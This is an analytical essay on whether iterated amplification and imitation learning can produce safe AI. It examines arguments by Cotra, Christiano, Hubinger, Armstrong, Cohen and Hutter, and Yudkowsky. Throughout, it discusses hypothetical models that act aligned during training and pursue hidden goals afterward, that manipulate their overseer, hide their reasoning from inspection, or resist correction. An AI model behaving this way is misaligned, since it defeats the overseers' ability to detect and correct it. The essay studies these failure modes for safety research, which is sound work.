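Speed matters too, even if people could undo each action separately. If 1,000 copies of an agent each take 100 actions an hour and developers retrain them once a day, the copies take 2.4 million actions between corrections. The low-stakes bound depends on ρ times k, so a very large k can make the bound large even when ρ is small.

Reversibility is therefore plausible for a student that gives verdicts to a person who can overrule them. For an agent with internet access and permission to change live systems, developers should assume that reversibility does not hold until they have shown otherwise for the particular tools involved. Buhl and colleagues expect that it probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. Their third and fourth claims both fail in such settings, because retraining may come too late and a few errors may be enough to cause serious harm. They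 suggest generating many candidate actions and applying something like online training to those before the agent acts, but they think this would only partly solve the problem.

### Catastrophe as bad imitation

Cohen and Hutter argued in *AI Magazine* in November 2025 that a highly advanced learner trained to imitate humans will probably imitate them well, and that an imitator that took over and let humanity die out would plainly be a bad copy of any human. Their argument does not depend on mistakes being reversible.

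The words "imitate them well" set the standard of agreement. Training rewards the learner for matching what people did in recorded situations, which is on-distribution agreement. But the conclusion covers everything the learner will ever do, including what it would do if it could seize power, a situation that no training record contains. Cohen and Hutter therefore need ordinary agreement to imply a limited form of worst-case agreement, in which the imitator may make mistakes but never catastrophic ones.

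They expect this mainly because an account on which people always act like people is simpler than one with strange exceptions, so a good learner should prefer it. Most of the six objections they answer describe how a learner might still come to act on an exception.

Krueger objected that a learner might replace human planning with a simpler, unlimited kind. Cohen and Hutter replied that the learner has to explain the whole dataset. It would be odd for it to model people as behaving normally in most situations and as perfect optimisers in a few. Even very thorough human work, such as spending hours on the wording of a paper, looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure the paper is good.

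Yudkowsky has argued that anything able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter extend this into an argument that the planner will seek control over people, and then respond that a plan does nothing until something carries it out. For example, an imitator might have to predict how someone would get computers manufactured by typing emails and using a bank account. Its planner may work out the right keystrokes, but no emails go out and no money moves. The planner would be dangerous only if it planned over the imitator's own outputs, and predicting human plans does not require that.

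The objection closest to the malign version of student C comes from work by Hubinger and colleagues on deceptive alignment. An imitator might contain an agent with its own goal, which copies people during training so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursues its goal in use. Cohen and Hutter give two replies:

- Such an agent needs to believe in a world that continues after the next training update. Nothing in imitation training makes this belief useful, because the agent only helps the network by improving its current prediction.
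- Some other part of the network must work out what a human would do, and during training the agent only approves the result. A component that always said yes would do just as well, so training should gradually turn the agent's parameters to better use.

They admit that their second reply is not conclusive, since it depends on how the network is built. The reply is harder to apply when the agent and the imitating part share parameters, though they think a version of it still works.

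Both replies concern an agent with plans of its own. If C approves patches containing its phrase because of an accidental association, there is no agent for training to remove, and if the phrase never appears in training, there may be no pressure to remove the association. Cohen and Hutter argue only about extinction, so this doesn't refute them, but their conclusion is much narrower than a guarantee that the student's reviews are safe.

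### Whether humans are safe or only weak

Critics of the evidence from human history argue that people may have failed to take control of humanity because they couldn't, and that we have no data on what they would do if they could. Defenders reply that most people have little desire for that much power and that hardly anyone would want everyone dead. This is a reasonable guess, but it is weaker evidence than a long record of people declining a real opportunity to take control would be.

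If imitators are safe mainly because they are no more powerful than people, their safety depends on keeping them that way. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) sees no reason to expect pure imitation to take a model beyond the ability of the humans it imitates. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that this does not cap the ability of real systems. Developers train them on writing from almost everyone rather than one person. The systems can also use tools, search through possibilities much faster than people can, and run as many copies that share information faster than human teams can by speaking or writing.

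Further training can also remove the protection. One commentator imagines a Pac-Man program that first learns from players who are kind to the ghosts, then trains to maximise its score and soon stops being kind. This fits Cohen and Hutter's view that long-term planners trained by reinforcement learning are a serious danger and that regulators should treat them differently from imitators.

It also limits how far the argument applies to current systems. Cohen and colleagues describe all leading language models as reinforcement learners held close to a predictive model, and they found that this restraint can fail. The argument therefore doesn't cover approval-based amplification, which also trains the student for reward.

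### An overseer nobody has observed

In imitative amplification, Cohen and Hutter's argument applies fairly directly to H′, the model that imitates the engineer, and to the first useful student, which learns from her unaided answers. Later students also learn only by imitation, but they imitate the engineer together with a model, which changes both premises of the argument.

We know a great deal about how humans behave from thousands of years of history and billions of lives, but we have no comparable record for an engineer who has been through twenty rounds of amplification. No such overseer has existed, so the fact that none has taken control of humanity is not evidence that one would be safe. The engineer's good character is some evidence about the team, but she sees only the answers to her subquestions and may not understand what they imply together.

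Cohen and Hutter also describe a learner that improves while its human target stays the same, and eventually imitates that target very well. In amplification, the target improves with every round, so the student may never become "advanced" compared with its teacher.

Departures from the overseer's behaviour may also be harder to recognise. Anyone can see that a model trying to wipe out humanity is not behaving like a typical human. But if an amplified overseer would propose a thousand changes to a power grid for reasons that no single person can follow, people may be unable to distinguish a faithful copy's proposals from a dangerous imitation's until the changes have taken effect.

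Anyone relying on a stronger guarantee of imitation, such as the one Cohen and colleagues proved for their online imitator, would still first have to show that a disaster would be sufficiently unlikely with the amplified overseer in charge.

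## Safety arguments that need more than ordinary agreement

Nobody can observe an engineer after twenty rounds of amplification until her team exists, so supporters of the method have tried to show that the way developers built the team would make it safe. They have made at least four such arguments, and each requires something different of the copy.

### Safety that passes from one model to the next

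The best-known argument is an induction, a form of proof in which a first case holds and each case guarantees the next. In *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Cotra presents it roughly like this:

1. The first model is safe.
2. If a model is safe, a person working with many copies of it forms a safe team.
3. If the team is safe, a model distilled from it is safe.
4. Therefore, every later model is safe.

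Cotra's word is "aligned", and she offers premises 2 and 3 as conditions that seem necessary, without claiming that anyone can yet meet them.

In her description of premise 3, the distilled model should behave as the person would have behaved, contain no misaligned optimisation, and keep the important parts of the person's values. A model could meet one of these demands and fail another. A table of all the engineer's verdicts would match her behaviour exactly, but it has no values. A well-meaning colleague shares her values and sometimes disagrees with her.

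The induction is valid only if "safe" means the same thing in every line, so its defenders have to choose one meaning and check both steps against it.

| Meaning of "safe" | What distillation must achieve | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Usually gives good answers | agreement on average | the next round asks different questions, and errors can build up |
| Never gives a catastrophic answer | no catastrophic difference on any input | harmless mistakes can combine into a catastrophic verdict |
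| Tries to help | the same aim | a helpful model may be too weak to judge its successor |

The difficulty in the second row comes from amplification. Suppose one copy of the model wrongly tells the engineer that a function never receives outside text, and another wrongly tells her that the function cannot delete files. Either mistake alone might do little harm, but together they may lead her to approve a patch that lets strangers delete the company's data.

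Strict agreement would automatically make premise 3 true for any kind of safety that depends only on answers. But strict agreement fails in the first round unless the first model is as capable as the person. Cotra assumes the first model is nearly at human level, but one reader concluded from Christiano's comments elsewhere that this part of her summary is misleading.

Small risks also add up over many rounds. In a discussion of the induction, one commenter supposed that each round has a 99.9% chance of preserving safety. The chance that the model is still safe is then about 90% after 100 rounds and 37% after 1,000. Developers could take fewer, larger steps, but each model would then have to judge a successor much more capable than itself.

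### Well behaved because it is weak

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018) that "preserving alignment" is not a valid concept, because a system is usually safe only for certain tasks and with certain powers. For example, a spam filter is safe as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages.

Let Tₙ be the tasks that model n performs and Pₙ the courses of action open to it. Armstrong accepts that developers could probably find a process with this property:

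if model n is safe on Tₙ using Pₙ, then model n + 1 is safe on Tₙ using Pₙ.

But the purpose of amplification is to produce a model that can do more. Developers need model n + 1 to be safe on Tₙ₊₁ using Pₙ₊₁, and the property above doesn't imply this. Suppose the engineer's first student could only comment on patches. It never deleted a backup because it had no way to, so its clean record is little evidence that a later student will be safe when it can change live systems.

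Another commenter gave an example in which the model's preferences stay the same. They place no weight on energy use, and each round multiplies the model's consumption by ten, starting from one watt. For several rounds nobody would notice. After ten rounds, the model uses ten gigawatts, about as much as ten large nuclear reactors produce.

A more faithful copy would not solve Armstrong's problem. He has no real objection to distillation and thinks that whether it works is mostly an empirical question. Even if a student matched its overseer exactly, the overseer's good record would be evidence only about the tasks it had already done and the powers it had already held.

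Faithful copying can even make things worse. Armstrong imagines a person who asks several copies of the model for a plan and stops the others as soon as one produces a plan she likes. Distillation then favours models that do this quickly. He thinks they could become extremely good at manipulating her after a few more rounds, and she would be relying on the same models to detect the manipulation.

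In a later discussion, Christiano told Armstrong that an "aligned" model must both behave well and assess its successor in a way that preserves alignment, including the successor's own tendency to preserve it. Armstrong agreed that this definition makes the induction work but found it far less intuitive. People would now have to ensure that the first model judges stronger models well, that those judge still stronger ones well, and so on.

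He expected that any property chosen for the induction would probably fail to carry over, be too narrow to make a system safe, or already contain everything people value, which would make the induction unnecessary. One commenter suggested avoiding these problems with a system that wants to help people, knows that it doesn't know how best to do so, and defers to them.

### Exact imitation of a tree of people

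Another way to argue for safety is to work out what perfect training would eventually produce, rather than check that each round preserves safety. A comment on Cotra's summary gives a simple version. Suppose the first model, model 0, is useless, and each team consists of one person and two copies of the current model. With perfect training, model n imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people. After ten rounds, the model imitates 1,023 people, and the commenter thought that imitating people was safe.

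In 2020 Hubinger developed this argument in terms of HCH. It can be set out as follows:

1. A model that does as well as possible in imitative amplification answers every question as HCH would.
2. HCH is safe.
3. A model that answers every question as a safe system would is itself safe.
4. Therefore, a model that does as well as possible is safe.

Premise 1 needs strict agreement on every input, so a perfect score on a fixed set of questions is not enough. If the 10,000 test patches were all the training data, student C would count as one of the best possible models. Hubinger notes that developers would have to keep enlarging the training data for the optimum to be exactly HCH.

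Hubinger cares whether the optimum is safe, even though no developer will reach it, because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people want once they optimise it hard. A student's approval rating might track the quality of its answers up to a point, after which a more capable student earns higher ratings by misleading the rater. With imitation, he argues, developers at least know what the best possible score leads to. He still expects that a model could adopt a substitute goal or become deceptive before reaching that score.

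The argument therefore gives developers a reason to choose imitation as a training target, but very little reason to trust any particular student. Hubinger makes this point in the discussion of *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI* (2021), an essay about making AI safe using current machine-learning methods. Suppose developers train a model to imitate Bob, whom everyone trusts, and know only that it behaves much as he does. Hubinger calls this model clearly unsafe to amplify and probably unsafe even to train. Yudkowsky said more bluntly that imperfect copies of Bob would kill you if they did vast amounts of work.

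Getting close to the optimum does not remove the problem, because later training can exploit the remaining gap. Cohen and colleagues found this with agents that were trained to maximize reward while being kept close to an imitator.

#### The right answers from a harmful computation

One commenter objected to premise 3. For any model that performs perfectly, there could be a second model that first hacks into the computer's operating system and then gives exactly the same answers. Or the second model might mistreat simulated minds as part of its computation. Either way, both models would get the same perfect score.

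Hubinger replied that he counts every channel between the model and the outside world as part of its output. By that definition, a model that hacked the operating system would differ from HCH and would not be optimal. The definition also covers Yudkowsky's cube-solving program, since its hidden phone signals count as output.

However, training that compares only written answers doesn't push the student to match HCH on the other channels. Developers would have to find those channels and either measure or block them. Hubinger's reply also doesn't cover the simulated minds, which could suffer without affecting any channel. The commenter acknowledged that a training objective might avoid the objection if it depended on more than the model's output. Such an objective would also constrain how the student reaches its answers, which strict agreement alone does not.

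#### Whether HCH is safe

Hubinger thinks HCH is probably safe because it consists of people whom developers can instruct. By "safe" he means free of malign failures, and he accepts that HCH would make ordinary mistakes. He adds in his overview of 11 proposals that the people in the tree might still follow a bad policy, by accident or on purpose. One commenter pointed out that human society also consists of people and often does things that no single intelligent person would decide to do.

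In 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. One winning entry in *Prize for probable problems* was a comment by Eric Langlois about teams in which each member sees only a small part of the problem. Christiano hoped this restriction would stop an attacker from corrupting any one member. Langlois argued that the team as a whole could probably still carry out any computation, so an attacker might write a question that made it run a program the attacker chose. Showing each member less might also make the attack harder for the team to recognise.

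Hubinger would instruct the people in HCH not to run arbitrary programs. Wei Dai replied that developers could also make HCH safe by instructing it to answer only simple arithmetic questions, so a claim that HCH is safe means little without a stated level of ability. Hubinger agreed, and thought a carefully instructed HCH was more likely to be too weak than to be unsafe. William Saunders suspected that many problems cannot be solved without searching for the answer people approve of most. If the people in HCH did this, they would bring back the dangers of training for approval.

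### A student that never works against the overseer

Christiano's own position requires much less of the copy. Its premises are roughly these:

1. The first model does no malign optimisation, meaning that it does not apply its intelligence to an end the overseer would reject.
2. A person can combine such models into a more capable team without introducing malign optimisation.
3. The team can recognise malign optimisation in the student, even when the harm is well hidden.
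4. Training can then prevent the student from doing it on any input.
5. Therefore, no student in the sequence works against its overseer, however often it is wrong.

This requires the one-sided form of worst-case agreement, limited to malign failures. Students A and B could both meet that standard, even though B works quite differently from the engineer. But a student must meet it on every input, because a single malign act could switch off the process that corrects mistakes.

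#### Whether safe parts make a safe team

Yudkowsky's main objection to premise 2 was that the good character of each part may have no effect on the whole. He imagined a system of people who each work for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic, and can learn algebra by evening. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced technique for training neural networks, unless they were carrying out an algorithm that none of them understood. In that case, none of them could tell whether the system was using the technique for good or evil.

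Christiano agreed that safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole, but he argued that systems become misaligned because of specific optimisation pressures. He planned to begin with weak agents that do no problematic optimisation, then combine them into more capable systems without introducing any such optimisation. He thought his real disagreement with Yudkowsky was about how far people can split difficult thinking into parts, and he hoped to settle it by experiment.

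The same dispute came up again in online discussion of whether each generation of AI systems could make the next one safe. One participant used iterated amplification to illustrate how safety might be preserved over several generations, provided that no model was egregiously misaligned. Another replied that if each person in the tree acted as a single logic gate, the tree could run any program, and that program could be unsafe even if every person was safe.

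#### Knowing what the student knows

Premise 3 is the problem of informed oversight. Suppose the engineer lets a student model propose fixes, and it recommends an older version of a library for compatibility. The student has detected a security hole in that version. The advice looks sensible, and comparing it with her own answer would show the engineer only that the recommended versions differ. To recognise the danger, she needs the information the student has about its own advice.

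Christiano hoped to achieve this by making the overseer smarter than the student and giving it insight into the student's thinking. For instance, a second model could share the student's parameters and learn to explain the student's actions. This second model would have access to much of the knowledge that led the student to choose the older version, but developers would still have to train it to report that knowledge truthfully.

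The engineer's team should have an advantage, because it contains many copies of a model about as capable as the student. Hubinger points out that the student could still become more capable than the team it imitates if it found a much more compact way to do the team's work. Even a stronger overseer might miss bad reasoning if hiding it is easier than finding it. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano listed informed oversight among the things that might prove impossible even if amplification works well. He thought it was most likely to be impossible where the overseer has to decide which behaviour is catastrophic.

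### Why a student might stay correctable

Premise 4 requires a trait that developers can train into the student and that holds on every input. Christiano's main candidate is corrigibility. Hubinger describes a corrigible system as one that tolerates or even helps with corrections, safeguards and improvements. According to a comment on *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, each model in Christiano's scheme should try to help the user and keep the user in control. Hopefully, it learns this from the human overseer and later models inherit it.

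A corrigible student does not have to know what the user values. If it remains willing to help, a more capable successor can find out later. The first student therefore has to copy the engineer's willingness to accept correction, but not her whole view of what matters.

Another hope is that corrigibility tolerates errors better than values do. A student that has learned slightly wrong values has a reason to stop people from correcting them, whereas it would seem to take a bigger error to make a student that has learned corrigibility resist correction. The commenter warned that this advantage may not be real. The scheme also depends on the person it starts with, because a religious fanatic who cared only about spreading her beliefs would not set the student a corrigible example.

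Langlois asked why anyone who could make distillation preserve corrigibility would need amplification, since they could distil the trait from a person and train a powerful agent that has it. Another commenter replied that distillation, as he understood it, starts with a powerful corrigible system and produces a faster one. He agreed that developers could skip amplification if they could manage without the powerful system.

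Yudkowsky doubts that corrigibility would survive as models become more capable. He compares a corrigible model to a highly intelligent system that insists 51 is prime, even though it is 3 × 17. The system would have to stop the rest of its arithmetic from ever correcting that belief. He thinks such a mind is possible but very hard to produce by training on human examples. Similarly, a capable planner would have to keep deferring to people even when its other reasoning showed that it could achieve more by not deferring.

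He also expects training to leave "weird squiggles" in a model, meaning odd behaviour on inputs that look ordinary. Christiano replied that the student only has to keep well away from actions that do irreversible harm, and doesn't have to follow a complicated boundary exactly. For example, a student that never touches backups doesn't need to distinguish safe changes to them from unsafe ones. He hoped that keeping this margin would not be much harder for a model than doing its task, and that developers could train for it.

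A commenter on Christiano's contest objected that safety depends on what a system does in extreme situations, which developers cannot easily test, and that the first round of training might already fail to preserve safety there. Christiano expected a student in such situations to fall back on habits from ordinary cases, and he mainly wanted it to stay corrigible. He thought corrigibility probably makes sense and is easy enough to learn, but said this was far from certain. He was even less confident that techniques for worst-case safety would prevent catastrophic failures outside the training distribution.

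#### How much developers must know about the student's aims

Developers would not need to know a student's aims if they could rule out every catastrophic answer, but Christiano doesn't think anyone can eliminate the catastrophic answers that result from benign failures. If developers forbid only malign failures, they need to know something about a failure's cause, because student C would give the same verdicts whether its fault was accidental or deliberate.

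These arguments still wouldn't need a full account of what the student wants, such as whether student B wants safe code, wants to agree with the engineer, or wants nothing at all. The engineer only has to rule out that any part of B is working out how to get something past her. That question is much narrower, but no number of B's verdicts can settle it. She needs evidence from inside the model, or a reason why its training could not have produced such reasoning.

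### A student that aims only to copy

Hubinger expects that a model which is already deceptive might hide its reasoning from anyone who inspects it. He therefore proposes checking early that the model is myopic, caring only about its own output. Applied to imitation, the plan in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI* comes to this:

1. A model whose only aim is to bring its answer as close as possible to that of a safe overseer has no reason to deceive anyone.
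2. Developers can tell whether a model that is not yet deceptive has this aim.
3. Early in training, before the model is capable of deception, they can use this check to obtain a model that has the aim.
4. Further training can keep the aim in place.
5. Therefore, the models that training produces later will not be deceptive either.

Developers would then test these models on many examples and correct the mistakes they found. They could trust these tests more than usual, because the model would not be trying to pass them while hiding a different goal.

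Let d(y, a) be the distance between the student's answer y and the overseer's answer a. A myopic student chooses y to minimise

d(y, a) for the present question.

A non-myopic student minimises the sum of d(yₜ, aₜ) over this question and all later ones, which its present answer may affect. Hubinger warns that it might give simpler and less useful answers to make the people who consult it easier to predict. For example, it might tell the engineer that a patch's safety depends on one easily checked number, because she would be easier to imitate next month if she believed it. A myopic student has no such reason to give her worse advice.

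A model that is myopic in this sense can still think ahead. If the engineer would delay a patch until Friday's backup had finished, a good imitator has to work out why the backup matters. Hubinger requires that it reason about Friday only to predict what the engineer would say.

Yudkowsky thought premise 1 assumed the hard part, and compared it to the mice's plan to put a bell on the cat. He argued that if a system's plans succeed over hours and days, something in it must be reasoning about those distant effects. Hubinger agreed, but denied that the model must also want the effects. Another participant replied that such reasoning puts a model very close to harmful strategic thinking. On this view, a system that plans far ahead while caring only about its next answer would be very unnatural.

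Another objection was that an accurate imitator of a deceptive overseer would also deceive people. Hubinger accepted this and said that developers must choose an overseer that would not deceive them. His argument therefore relies on something like the premise that HCH is safe. He also suspects that HCH is not capable enough for the most important tasks. As a possible replacement, he suggests training the model to find the hypothesis that maximizes the product of its plausibility according to HCH and the probability it assigns to the observed data. The model would then no longer be copying any overseer's answer.

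#### What would select the aim of copying

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, asked why a model trained to imitate HCH wouldn't end up with HCH's long-term goals. Two students of the engineer might reject the same patch for different reasons. One thinks, "She wants safe code, so she would reject this patch." The other thinks, "I want safe code, so I reject this patch." They give the same answers in training, and both need to know how to make code safe. Ngo thought it would be much more natural for a model to learn the goal itself than to learn the idea of imitating someone who has it.

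In an earlier discussion of the same question, Hubinger stressed that imitative training scores the student's answers only by how far they are from the overseer's, not by their effects, so it gives no extra reward for manipulating the overseer. His critics replied that this describes the training, not the student's thinking, and they doubted that myopic training would make the student think myopically.

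In 2021 Hubinger agreed with Ngo that training on imitation alone would most likely produce a model with some other aim. He relied on the check to find a model with the right aim, and on later training to keep it. Ngo asked why myopia should be easier to obtain than obedience to humans. Hubinger replied that researchers already know how to build myopic optimisers if capability doesn't matter, but nobody knows how to build an optimiser that obeys humans at any level of capability.

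He also pointed to LCDT, a decision rule under which a model assumes that its choices cannot influence any other agent. He took it as evidence that developers can describe myopia precisely if they can describe what an agent is. Joe Collman, who had examined LCDT, agreed that it removes the incentives Hubinger worried about but expected it to be too broken for useful work. To imitate HCH, a model may have to simulate people or something like them. Under LCDT, it would assume that nothing it changed elsewhere in the simulation could affect those people, so it would reason very badly about them.

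Cohen and Hutter argued in 2025 that a model gains nothing in imitation training from a hidden agent that merely approves each human-like answer while waiting to act. Their argument helps against one kind of deceptive student, but it doesn't address Ngo's case, where the overseer's goal helps the student find the right answer on every question, so training doesn't select against it.

Hubinger guessed that premise 2, the check for myopia, would be the hardest part of his plan. A reader was more worried about premise 4. The check works only on models that are not deceptive, but a new, more capable model might become deceptive during the training that the check is supposed to guide. Developers would then need some other method to know that they could safely rely on the check. The reader asked why developers who had such a method would need myopia.

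#### An aim the engineer does not have

The engineer is trying to get safe code, not to match anyone else's verdict. A student model with her aim would have a goal about what happens after it answers, so it would fail Hubinger's check. To pass, the student would have to represent her aim well enough to predict her verdicts without adopting that aim.

Verified myopia therefore requires something different from agreement in reasons. Both students could pass an interchange test on the engineer's subquestions, because the test does not reveal their aims. If the engineer were about to approve a dangerous patch by mistake, only the myopic student would be trying to repeat her mistake, and Hubinger's check would keep that student.
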